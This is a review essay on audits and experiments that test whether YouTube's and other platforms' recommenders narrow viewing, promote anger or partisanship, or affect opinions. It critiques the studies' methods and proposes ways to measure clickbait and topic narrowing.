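In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of records from a mobile news app to compare the variety of articles the app recommended to each user with the variety of articles the user opened. On a normalised entropy scale from 0 to 1, the recommendations scored 0.288 higher. But the app had logged about 95,000 recommendations and only 17,500 clicks, so the recommendations had far more chances to cover different subjects. The gap is therefore not enough to show that users rejected the variety they were offered.

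For users with at least five clicks, Park drew as many recommendations as the user had clicks and compared the two again. The gap fell to 0.032, and for users with at least ten clicks it was about 0.010. Some of the fall may have come from leaving out light users, but the unequal counts probably caused most of the original gap.

A gap remained on another measure. Among 251 users with enough data, the HHI of clicks was 0.082 higher than that of an equal number of recommendations. The two measures can give different results because Park's entropy is relative to the number of categories that appear in each sample. Someone who divides their clicks equally between two categories gets the maximum score of 1, as does someone who divides them equally among ten, but their HHIs are 0.5 and 0.1. A person who reads about fewer subjects can therefore have a higher HHI without a lower entropy score.

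The remaining gap doesn't show that readers chose narrowly from what the recommender offered, because most clicks came through headlines, category pages and other parts of the app. Where Park could compare clicks with that day's recommendations, only 11.29% of the articles people opened were on the list. Nobody randomly changed the recommendations, so we can't tell from the records what the same people would have read under a different system.

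Count matching is better for finding out whether a recommender makes each choice more like the last. To measure the range of subjects a person encounters, the raw count is better, because consuming more is one way to encounter more subjects. If a recommender leads someone from two podcasts a month to ten, they may hear about five new subjects, and comparing two podcasts with two would not show this increase.

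## Tests of YouTube with automated accounts

To separate what YouTube recommends from what viewers choose, researchers set up automated accounts that choose videos by a fixed rule, and record the recommendations. The results of these tests, called audits, seem to conflict. Accounts that keep choosing angry or conspiratorial videos get more of them, while accounts with no viewing history quickly move from serious subjects to popular entertainment. None of the audits measured whether thumbnails were misleading, so the closest evidence on sensational content comes from a test with angry videos.

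### How an audit works

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) describes how these tests usually work. Researchers create accounts and train each one by having it watch a set of videos, which gives it a viewing history. Each account then opens a starting video and follows a rule, such as always watching the first recommendation, while a program records the videos YouTube recommends at every step. The researchers compare the results with those of control accounts that differ only in the one thing they want to test.

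An audit can explore only a tiny part of what YouTube might recommend. Chandio and colleagues saw at least 40 recommendations beside each video, so an account that chose one recommendation ten times in a row could take about 10 million billion different routes. Each account can follow only one of them, because every video it watches affects the later recommendations.

Even identical accounts get different recommendations, since YouTube constantly adds videos and tests new versions of its system on some users. Chandio and colleagues therefore ran matching accounts within seconds of each other. They counted a difference between two set-ups only if it was larger than the usual difference between identical accounts.

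A well-run audit can measure what YouTube offers to an account that follows a given rule, but not what people choose. Suppose each list of 20 recommendations includes one angry video. An account that always picks the angriest video will watch an angry one every time, while an account that picks at random will do so 5% of the time. Real viewers could fall anywhere between the two, or avoid angry videos altogether. The audit also can't show what they would have watched without the recommendations. Training accounts on real people's viewing histories solves part of this problem.

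### Accounts that always chose the angriest video

Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, created 560 signed-in accounts. Each began with a video about news, fitness or gaming, or with a randomly selected one. At each of the next 100 steps, a program retrieved the 20 "up next" recommendations, scored their transcripts for a particular emotion, and added the highest-scoring video to the account's watch history.

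Some accounts selected for anger, which the program measured by counting words associated with it. Others selected for grievance, group language such as "we" and "they", negative feeling, or positive feeling. Control accounts picked at random. The last group picked the transcripts with the highest proportion of the letter *h*, to check whether YouTube would reinforce a preference that no viewer has.

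YouTube might recommend angry videos because the account has watched many of them, or because an angry video is playing now. To separate these causes, Habib and Nithyanand also requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in. At regular intervals they collected the recommendations beside a fixed set of videos, which was the same for every account. The table gives the differences in the average anger score of the recommendations:

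| Subject | Beside the chosen angry videos, compared with control accounts | Beside the same angry videos, signed in compared with signed out | Beside fixed videos, compared with control accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | +138% | −8% | +14% |
| Fitness | +271% | −6% | Not reported |
| Gaming | +116% | −9% | +6% |
| Random | +90% | −8% | +7% |

The increases for gaming and random videos in the last column could be due to chance.

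Most of the shift therefore came from the video that was playing. A signed-out visitor who opened one of these videos got slightly angrier recommendations than an account that had been watching angry videos. Clearing the watch history would probably do little for a viewer who keeps opening them. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that personalisation may dampen the effect because YouTube also aims for variety. Another possible reason is that the history covers several subjects, so signed-in recommendations include videos that have little to do with the current one.

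The gap between the anger-seeking accounts and the control accounts appeared almost at once and then grew slowly. On the researchers' normalised scale, it started at about 0.9 and rose by 0.005 with each video, which would bring it to about 1.4 after 100 videos. The researchers can't tell whether the gap grew because YouTube's estimate of the accounts' preference became more certain or because the accounts found angrier videos as they went along.

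The paper's title singles out negative emotions, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. Positive feeling in the videos rose by 4% to 49% when accounts looked for it, much less than anger did. The percentages exaggerate the contrast if angry words are rarer to begin with, since a small absolute change is then a large percentage. In standard deviations, the rise was 0.48 to 1.11 for anger and 0.06 to 0.53 for positive feeling. Compared with the fixed random videos, the accounts that preferred positive videos had a statistically significant 13% increase in positive feeling, while the 7% increase in anger was not significant.

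It is also unclear how far YouTube was responding to emotion rather than subject. If an account picks a video about a murder trial because the transcript is full of angry words, YouTube may recommend more videos about murder trials because of the subject. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge this problem. The results for the accounts that looked for the letter *h* may be another sign of it. Their recommendations scored 20% to 32% higher on that measure than the control accounts' did, perhaps because videos on similar subjects share vocabulary, but only the smallest of these increases was statistically significant.

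The audit covered only the "up next" list, so it doesn't show what YouTube would have recommended on the home page. The accounts never liked, disliked or searched for videos, so YouTube had fewer signals than it gets from a real person. The scores came only from transcripts, so an angry video scored the same whether its thumbnail was accurate or misleading. The audit is therefore evidence about sensational content and only indirectly about clickbait.

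### Shorts that began with serious subjects

A group at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock has run several audits of YouTube Shorts and found that recommendations moved from serious subjects to general entertainment. The largest, *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025), started from 4,542 videos about the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, or general subjects. A program opened each video in a browser with no account or history, then scrolled through 50 recommendations. It repeated this with three viewing times per video: 3 seconds, 15 seconds, and the full length up to a minute. An AI model labelled the titles and transcripts.

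Relevance to the original political subject fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, regardless of viewing time, and entertainment soon made up most of the recommendations. Average views, likes and comments also jumped at the first recommendation and then mostly levelled off, so popular videos gained their advantage immediately rather than gradually over the 50 steps.

Cakmak and Agarwal, in *Unpacking Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts by Analyzing Thumbnails*, found a similar change using thumbnails. News made up nearly 40% of the subjects in their starting videos about the South China Sea, and politics about 15%. By the fifth recommendation, crafts, gaming, dance, pets and memes had replaced most of the original material. An AI model described what each thumbnail showed, but nobody checked whether the thumbnail matched the video. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in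 YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) also found a change of subject, using still frames from the videos. These results support one another less than independent studies would, because the same team produced them with similar methods and often on the same subject.

Popularity bias could explain the jump to popular entertainment, because the recommender's only data on a visitor is one opened video. The political starting videos also came from searches for specialised terms, so almost any other Short would probably be more popular. If most Shorts are entertainment, even a random feed would move away from videos about the South China Sea. The audits didn't compare the recommendations with a random feed, so they can't show how much the ranking contributed to the shift.

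Cakmak and colleagues conclude that longer viewing did not prevent the change of subject. But their program played every video for the same length of time. It played a full minute of the naval stand-off and then a full minute of the dance clip, so its behaviour showed no preference for the first. A person interested in the South China Sea would watch the first and swipe past the second. The audit therefore does not show whether Shorts would keep recommending a serious subject to someone who showed a preference for it.

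Advertisements complicate the comparison of viewing times. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, found that YouTube inserted an advertisement about every fifth position when the program watched everything in full. They had not filtered out the advertisements, so popularity and anger dipped at regular intervals.

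Dagtas and colleagues also compared Shorts with ordinary videos. On ordinary videos, popularity rose gradually over several steps instead of jumping at the first. In both formats, anger fell as the program followed recommendations without regard to emotion. On Shorts, it fell from about 0.3 to just under 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while joy increased. These results are compatible with the emotion audit, where accounts deliberately looked for anger. Together, the two studies suggest that YouTube readily supplies angry videos to someone who keeps choosing them but doesn't push every visitor towards them.

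### French news without a viewing history

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) also used accounts without a history. Their data come from 17 January to 10 April 2022, during the French presidential campaign. YouTube has changed its recommender since then, so the results may no longer describe what French viewers see.

In each of over 12,000 sessions, a program opened a clean browser, played a random video from YouTube's French news section for about five minutes, and then let autoplay choose four more. Over the five steps, recommendations of videos from established news outlets fell by 28.6%, while recommendations of videos by politicians and creators native to YouTube rose by 27.5%. The press lost more than radio and television, with its recommendations falling from 24,000 to 8,000.

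Figeac and colleagues interpret this as a structural bias against established journalism. But established outlets still accounted for about 70% of recommendations from classified sources at the fifth step, down from 80% at the first. The sessions also started in YouTube's news section, so some movement towards other sources was likely once autoplay moved outside it.

Because the program's viewing history was removed, it can't explain the starting pattern. What other people watched, which YouTube also uses to rank videos, and what creators uploaded could still affect it. If politicians and independent creators posted far more videos than newspapers during the campaign, they could have gained recommendations even if the ranking didn't favour them. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't separate the effect of ranking from that of supply.

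### Accounts that watched conspiracy videos

A viewing history can have the opposite effect from the jump to popular entertainment. Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, split 20 signed-in accounts into four groups that chose videos differently. The control group watched only videos without conspiracy theories. The other three groups watched conspiracy videos, which one group chose using non-personalised recommendations, another using partly personalised ones and the third using fully personalised ones. Each account watched 15 videos. After each video, a program collected the top 20 recommendations on the home page, and a classifier labelled them as conspiracy-related or not.

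The accounts that watched conspiracy videos were quickly recommended a much larger share of them than the control accounts were. The effect seemed stronger when the accounts chose from personalised recommendations, but this comparison is weak because there were only 20 accounts. When the researchers then showed the accounts only ordinary videos, the conspiracy recommendations receded, but much less readily than they had appeared.

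That asymmetry could arise even if YouTube doesn't favour conspiracy theories. If an account watches 15 conspiracy videos and then 15 ordinary ones, half of its history is still about conspiracies. A recommender that gave equal weight to everything in the history would keep recommending conspiracy videos. The first 15 videos had a bigger effect because the account had nothing else in its history. To test for favouritism, researchers could have accounts watch videos on another narrow subject, such as model trains, and see whether their recommendations were just as hard to change back.

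Schellingerhout and colleagues tested only the effect of changing what someone watches. A person who wanted fewer conspiracy videos could also press "Not interested", which removed most unwanted recommendations from the home page in an earlier audit.

The Shorts and conspiracy results show opposite kinds of homogenisation. Suppose ten people each start with a different serious subject. If YouTube moves them all to the same popular clips, the group's viewing becomes less diverse, although each person may now see crafts, dance and gaming instead of one subject. If YouTube gives each person more of their starting subject, each person's viewing becomes less diverse, but the group still watches ten different subjects. The same recommender can do both, depending on how much it knows about the viewer.

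### Why audits disagree

Some audits have found that YouTube promotes mainstream videos over niche ones, and others have found the reverse. Chandio and colleagues changed one part of an audit at a time to see whether differences in method could explain the conflicting results.

They trained accounts on 32 videos that were either niche, such as videos arguing that the Earth is flat, or mainstream, such as popular videos debunking the idea. The accounts then opened either an obscure starting video with 7,100 views or a popular one with 3.8 million, on a subject outside the training set. The table shows the average number of views of the recommended videos, combining the two sets of results for each set-up:

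| Training videos | Popular starting video | Obscure starting video |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 8.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Niche | 4.9 million | 1.8 million |

Switching all 32 training videos changed the average by about 4 million views, and switching only the starting video changed it by about 3 million, so one recent video mattered almost as much as the whole training set. A researcher who used mainstream videos for training and a popular one to start could conclude that YouTube favours popular videos, while one who used niche videos for both could conclude that it leads people to obscure ones.

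Average views also fell with depth, from 13.7 million at the first step to 6.0 million at the tenth, and the variety of channels fell from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. Dagtas and colleagues found that popularity rose with depth on ordinary videos, but their starting videos were about a specialised political subject, whereas most of the accounts in this audit started with a popular video. Recommendations may move towards a middle level of popularity, whether they start above or below it.

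Clearing an account's viewing history changed the popularity and subjects of its recommendations. Being signed in made no detectable difference compared with staying signed out and keeping YouTube's cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. Watching all of each video rather than only 10% also made no detectable difference. Following the last recommendation instead of the first made no clear difference to popularity or channel variety, though the subjects differed slightly. Chandio and colleagues didn't test how the number of training videos affects the results.

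These findings can save money, since signed-in accounts cost $8 a month each. But Chandio and colleagues compared only a few runs of each set-up, and the results varied a lot, so failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Two sets of runs with the same mainstream training and popular starting video averaged 7.2 million and 10.7 million views. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the margin of error was too wide to rule out a difference of more than 3 million views.

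Chandio and colleagues also point to audits by Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) and Haroon and colleagues (2022), which reached opposite conclusions about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right. The two teams differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video they watched and which videos they started from. The starting videos are the most likely cause of the disagreement, given how much a single starting video changed the recommendations in Chandio and colleagues' own tests. But nobody has rerun either audit with the other's starting videos.

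## Experiments that separate YouTube's recommendations from viewers' preferences

Audits with automated accounts can show what YouTube recommends to an account that follows a fixed rule, but not what real people would have watched under a different recommender. Two experiments come closer to showing that. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts copy real people's viewing and then follow recommendations instead. On average, the recommendations were less partisan than what the people had watched. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and altered its recommendations. This changed what people watched much more clearly than what they believed. Both experiments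 measured political slant, not clickbait or the range of topics people watch, but researchers could adapt both designs to study those effects.

Counting clicks on recommendations probably overstates their effect, since people might have found some of the same things anyway. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), earlier estimates based on such counts put recommenders' share of a site's activity and revenue at roughly 10% to 30%.

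### Records of what people watch

Panel studies record what a group of people watch over many months. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, these studies have found that people don't, on average, watch more "radical" content on YouTube over time or within a session. Their YouTube viewing also closely matches what they look at elsewhere on the web. Liu and colleagues add that people often reach political videos through links on other sites, and that viewers of extreme channels tend to subscribe to them.

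This suggests that many people bring their existing tastes to YouTube. But a stable average can hide large changes in a few people. Suppose five viewers go from no far-right videos a month to 20 each, while ten others go from ten each to none. The total stays at 100, so the average doesn't change.

Panel records also usually list only the videos people watched. If YouTube recommended ten far-right videos and the viewer ignored them all, the record would include none of them.

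### Accounts that copied real viewers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They took runs of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from people who had watched at least 140, and chose 125 of these histories. In 32, the news videos were almost all centrist. The other 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Such histories made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have included hardly any. The researchers classified people by their first 60 videos alone, so what people watched later didn't affect who was selected.

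For each history, four signed-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same viewing record for all of them. For the next 60 videos, each account did something different:

- One watched what the real person had watched next.
- One always took the top recommendation beside the current video.
- One picked at random from the top 30 recommendations beside the video.
- One picked at random from the top 15 recommendations on the home page.

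The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because identical accounts can get different recommendations. That produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. The accounts watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and got through several months of viewing in two or three days.

Every video received its channel's partisanship score. The average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.08. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call a video centrist if it scores between −0.08 and 0.08, right-wing from 0.08 to 0.16, and far-right above that. Negative scores work the same way for the left. They then calculated

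preference = average score of what the real person watched − average score of what the rule-following account watched

If the real person's videos average 0.15 and the account that followed recommendations averages 0.10, preference is the difference, 0.05. A positive number means the person watched videos that were more partisan, on average, than those the recommendations alone would have supplied.

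### How large the gaps were

| Rule the account followed | Gap | Confidence interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top recommendation beside the video | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random recommendation beside the video | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random recommendation on the home page | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

These differences are modest. Someone whose videos averaged 0.17, just inside the far-right range, would average about 0.12 if they watched what the home page recommended. They would still watch right-wing videos, but fewer far-right ones.

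The figures are intercepts from regressions that also include the number of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos in the first 60. The gaps describe an average user if the researchers entered these counts as differences from the average, but the article doesn't specify whether they did. If they entered the raw counts, the gaps describe someone who had watched none of these videos, and the average gap would be different. The intervals may also be too narrow, since the regressions use individual videos as observations and the videos came from only 125 histories.

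The gap was larger for people who watched more far-right content. Each extra far-right video in the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 20 more would widen it by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. For centrist viewers, all four accounts watched similarly non-partisan videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same paper, put the effect size for this group below 0.2, which researchers usually consider small.

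The results for centrists are the better test of whether YouTube pushes people towards extremes, because a recommender can easily look moderate beside viewers who watch mostly far-right videos. A random selection of YouTube videos would presumably average close to 0, so YouTube could recommend far more partisan videos to these viewers than a random feed would and still recommend less partisan ones than they choose themselves.

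Hosseinmardi and colleagues got similar results for far-left viewers, and also when they subscribed the accounts of the heaviest far-right viewers to those viewers' three most-watched channels. They also looked at people who had watched several far-right videos among the last six before the accounts separated. Panel research had shown that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, but had not shown whether the viewer or the recommender was responsible. After bursts of three or four far-right videos, the real people watched more partisan videos than the accounts that followed recommendations. The researchers conclude that a burst reflects a change in what the person wants.

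### When someone stops watching far-right videos

A separate test measured how quickly recommendations change when a viewer's habits do. For each of 44 far-right viewers' histories, the researchers had accounts watch either 30 or 120 videos from that history, then switch to the history of a randomly chosen centrist.

| | Recommendations beside the video | Home page |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant became neutral | Within about 30 videos | After about 30 videos |
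| Far-right videos disappeared | After 30 to 40 videos | A few remained after 90 |
| After 120 far-right videos instead of 30 | Changed just as fast | Changed more slowly |

The difference makes sense if recommendations beside a video depend mostly on the video that is playing, as Habib and Nithyanand found with angry videos. The home page has no current video, so its recommendations depend more on the viewer's history. This also fits the conspiracy audit, in which the home page changed back slowly.

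The researchers say that their accounts compressed several months of activity into a few days, so 30 videos could represent weeks of desktop viewing for a typical person in the panel. Few people change their viewing habits as completely as those accounts did. Someone who still chose a far-right video one time in five would probably still see similar videos beside it. In the sleep-reminder experiment, where real people kept responding to what they were offered, changes to the feed lasted for weeks.

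The scores are another weakness. Every video from a channel gets the same score, and the main analysis leaves out the 20% of videos that had none, though the researchers repeated it with estimated scores for those. The panel doesn't cover phones. The accounts ran in early 2023, after YouTube's 2019 reduction in borderline recommendations, so the results can't show what the older system did, and they may not describe the current one. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of that platform after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

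### What the subtraction counts as preference

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing on YouTube mostly reflects individual preferences. But they count as preference everything that made the real person's viewing differ from the rule, including searches, subscriptions, links from friends and any recommendations the person chose to click.

That last part matters because the real people were using YouTube's recommendations too. The experiment compares a person who chooses among recommendations and other videos with an account that follows recommendations blindly. It doesn't include a person who has no recommendations. Here is an invented example of why that could change the conclusion:

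| How the viewer finds videos | Average partisanship |
|---|---|
| Search and subscriptions only | 0.10 |
| Also picks the most partisan recommendations | 0.15 |
| Follows recommendations at random | 0.08 |

The viewer watches more partisan videos with the recommender than without it, because it helps them find videos they wouldn't have found themselves. But the subtraction gives 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, which makes the recommender appear to have a moderating effect. The increase requires both the viewer's preference and the recommender, so a subtraction can't assign it to just one of them.

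A similar problem is that earlier recommendations have already shaped a user's history, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a woman starts using YouTube in 2019 with centrist tastes, and its recommendations gradually lead her to videos that average 0.12 by 2022. If her current recommendations average 0.09, the subtraction gives a preference of 0.03, which implies that YouTube moderates her viewing, even though its recommendations changed her taste over the previous three years.

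The experiment therefore estimates what happens over the next 60 videos if someone with a given history stops choosing for themselves. It doesn't estimate how much the feedback loop contributed to that history.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that preferences and the platform influence each other, but their design doesn't separate the two over time. The best evidence in their defense comes from the panel studies, which found no rise in average consumption of radical videos over the months. Consumption should have risen if recommendations steadily made people's tastes more extreme. In the short run, too, the gap between the accounts in their own experiment didn't noticeably grow or shrink over the 60 videos. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, the average slant of recommendations to very right-wing accounts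 rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale from −1 to 1, as the accounts followed those recommendations.

This evidence makes a fast loop that affects most viewers unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a slow loop or one that affects few people. Someone whose taste changed before a panel study began would look stable throughout it, and people who lost interest could offset the few who became more extreme.

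Researchers could avoid inherited histories by simulating the viewers. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 American election. An AI model controlled each account and responded to posts according to one of 14 fixed descriptions of a person, which the team based on census and political survey data. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of followed accounts. Because the team wrote the descriptions beforehand, X's recommendations couldn't have shaped the simulated viewers' tastes. But because those tastes were fixed, this method leaves out the part of the loop in which people come to like what they are shown.

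The most direct test, which probably only YouTube could run, would randomly withhold recommendations from some new users for a year or more. It would then give everyone the same recommendations and compare what the two groups choose.

### People on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues studied real people, so they could measure whether recommendations changed opinions as well as viewing. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants used a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. The first experiment was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

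Each session began with an assigned video, and the participant then chose the next from four recommendations. This happened up to four times, so nobody watched more than five videos. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each before skipping ahead. The researchers randomly gave people one of two kinds of recommendations:

- Balanced recommendations had two liberal videos and two conservative ones.
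- Slanted recommendations had three videos on the same side as the one the person had just watched, and one on the other side.

The options came from YouTube's own recommendations for each video. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes how the researchers collected them. For gun control, they followed recommendations from two starting videos until they had a network of about 78,000 videos. They removed videos on other subjects and used people and software to label the rest as for or against gun control. The recommendations weren't personalised, so the site imitated only what YouTube suggests for a given video.

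Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and used the first answers to classify participants as liberals, moderates or conservatives. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a liberal or conservative video chosen at random.

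### The effect on viewing

On average across the three experiments, slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points, compared with balanced recommendations.

Some change would occur even if people clicked at random, because the slanted menu offers more videos from one side. At the first choice, three of the four options match the starting video, so a random click matches it 75% of the time. At the second choice, the chance depends on what the person picked first:

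0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

It falls to 56% and then 53% at the last two choices. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced menu, so random clicking would produce a difference of about 12 points. Conservatives' choices changed by this amount and liberals' by about half as much.

Liberals and conservatives also favoured their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by clicking at random. In this setting, replacing one recommendation in four therefore affected viewing at least as much as people's political preferences did, which weighs against the conclusion that preferences dominate on YouTube.

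The experimental site probably weakened the influence of preferences. Participants couldn't search, use subscriptions or switch to a music video. They could identify a video's political side from the recommendation page more often than by chance, but not reliably, and liberal videos about gun control were especially hard to recognise. The AI model GPT-4V identified the side correctly 84% of the time, so the thumbnails and titles contained clues that people missed.

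The recommendations sometimes affected watch time too. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations led moderates who started with a liberal video to watch 7.3 minutes longer. In the first, they led moderates who started with a conservative video to watch 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of their "moderates" leaned liberal and disliked getting one conservative video after another.

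Several of the researchers worked with CSSLab, a University of Pennsylvania research group. Its summary of the study, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, describes the effects on both viewing and political views as limited. That fits the results for political views but understates the changes in viewing that the paper reports.

### The effect on opinions

In most comparisons, slanted recommendations had no statistically significant effect on opinions. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video did so by 0.05.

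One step on a five-point survey question is worth 0.25 on this scale, so an effect of 0.03 is equivalent to 12% of people moving one step on every question, and an effect of 0.05 to 20%. The results that weren't significant don't rule out small effects. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, for example, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.04, or 16% of people moving one step.

The slant of recommendations also had no detectable effect on trust in the media or on hostility towards the other party.

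The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. They couldn't choose what to watch next, as when YouTube plays the next video automatically. Nearly 90% said they had learned something, but the increasingly extreme sequences affected opinions no differently from the constant ones. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations for the videos they had collected and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. The increasingly extreme sequences therefore moved viewers further towards extreme videos than those recommendations did.

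### Whether the experiments could have detected more

Liu and colleagues argue that short messages often change opinions, in response to the objection that nobody becomes an extremist in 23 minutes. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal as theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some of the strongest effects came from political videos under a minute long.

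This is a fair answer to the claim that a short session can't change anyone's mind. But experiments on persuasive videos often compare people who watch one with people who don't, while in these experiments everyone watched videos about the same policy and only the mixture differed. The reply also leaves open whether small effects add up. A change of 0.005 per session would almost certainly be too small for the experiments to detect, but over 40 sessions it would add up to 0.2 if none of it wore off. Liu and colleagues accept that months or years of exposure could have effects they didn't measure.

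A longer experiment did find an effect on a related outcome. For ten days during the American presidential campaign, researchers reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Showing more or fewer posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility changed people's feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale, or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two results don't contradict each other, because this experiment targeted hostile posts and measured feelings towards a party instead of opinions about a policy.

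Liu and colleagues also argue that their samples were large enough. They calculate that the first three experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on opinions as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. They also note that, among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This difference was two to three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect.

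However, the starting video affects viewing much more than the recommendations do. Suppose moderates click at random. With slanted recommendations, they watch about 3.5 conservative videos out of five if they start with a conservative one and 1.5 if they start with a liberal one, a difference of two. With a conservative start, switching from balanced to slanted recommendations raises the number only from 3 to 3.5.

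If opinions change in proportion to the videos people watch, the recommendations should have about a quarter of the effect of the starting video. That is half to three-quarters of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect, so the experiments might have had only a 25% to 50% chance of finding it. The results are good evidence against large immediate effects, but they can't show that slanted recommendations persuade people any less than we would expect from the extra videos they lead people to watch.

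The choice of menus contributed to this problem. Liu and colleagues describe the slanted version as dramatically more slanted than YouTube, but it replaced only one video in four. Menus with four videos from the same side would have doubled that difference at the first choice, but they would also have removed people's freedom to switch sides, which the researchers wanted to preserve.

Payment may matter as well. The researchers recruited people for the first, second and fourth experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Recruitment for the first was slow, so they raised the pay from $1.50 to $2 for later surveys and dropped their quota on political views. The resulting sample was 59% liberal and 30% conservative. After excluding repeat participants and people who didn't engage with the site, they had 6,044 people to analyse across the first three experiments.

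Paid participants might be less attentive than people who choose to watch political videos, which would weaken any effect, or they might be easier to persuade because they have thought less about the subject. Liu and colleagues say that the effect on people who choose such media matters most, but their participants could choose only among videos about the assigned policy. They repeated the minimum wage experiment with participants from the polling company YouGov, which reduces their dependence on Mechanical Turk. Both significant effects of recommendations on opinions came from the YouGov sample. The source of participants may have made a difference, but this sample was also the largest, which made effects easier to detect.

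The researchers consider a much larger experiment impractical because they already struggled to recruit enough people for sessions this long. They also can't rule out a strong effect on a small group. If slanted recommendations moved 2% of people by 0.5 and nobody else, the average would change by only 0.01.

### What applies to clickbait

For clickbait, the effect on viewing is more relevant than the effect on opinions. Someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail wastes time even if their beliefs don't change, and the creator still gets the view. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that people watch more of a type of video when the recommendation menu contains more of it. This would probably apply to videos with misleading thumbnails too, perhaps more strongly, since those thumbnails are designed to attract clicks.

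The finding that recommendations were more moderate than viewers' own choices is less likely to apply to clickbait. Far-right videos appeal to a small minority, so a recommender that learns partly from other people's viewing will tend to mix in more mainstream videos. A thumbnail of a celebrity in jail may appeal to almost everyone, so the same process could promote it. YouTube had also made a particular effort to reduce recommendations of borderline political content.

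Hosseinmardi and colleagues also scored their sequences by popularity, using views, likes and comments. Following recommendations had no consistent effect on popularity. Popular videos aren't necessarily clickbait, but the analysis shows that researchers can use the same method beyond politics.

### Replaying histories to measure clickbait

Researchers could adapt the method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues by scoring each video on whether its title and thumbnail match its content, then doing the same subtraction. Labelling all 201,915 videos the accounts watched would cost a little over $8,000 at the four cents per video that Naveed and colleagues paid for an AI model's judgement. People would also have to check a sample by hand.

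The researchers would need to save each thumbnail when it appeared, because creators can replace thumbnails or test several at once. The old browsing records contain only web addresses and viewing times, so a new panel of volunteers would have to install software that saves the thumbnails they see.

The rules for choosing videos would also have to change, because clickbait works by influencing which video a viewer picks, and an account that picks at random ignores thumbnails. AI agents like those of Morosini and colleagues could choose by title and thumbnail without knowing what the videos contain. Half the agents could leave as soon as a video didn't match its title or thumbnail, while the other half watched to the end. If YouTube then recommended more clickbait to the agents that stayed, the difference would measure how much leaving early reduces the clickbait a viewer is shown. Researchers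 would first have to check the agents' choices against real people's clicks, because an AI model may be harder or easier to fool than a person.

Measuring topic narrowing would be simpler, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues already collected each video's YouTube category. They could calculate the HHI of each account's last 60 videos. Suppose a real person watched 50% politics and 10% each of five other categories, while the account that followed recommendations watched 80% politics and 20% music:

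real person: 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30

following recommendations: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

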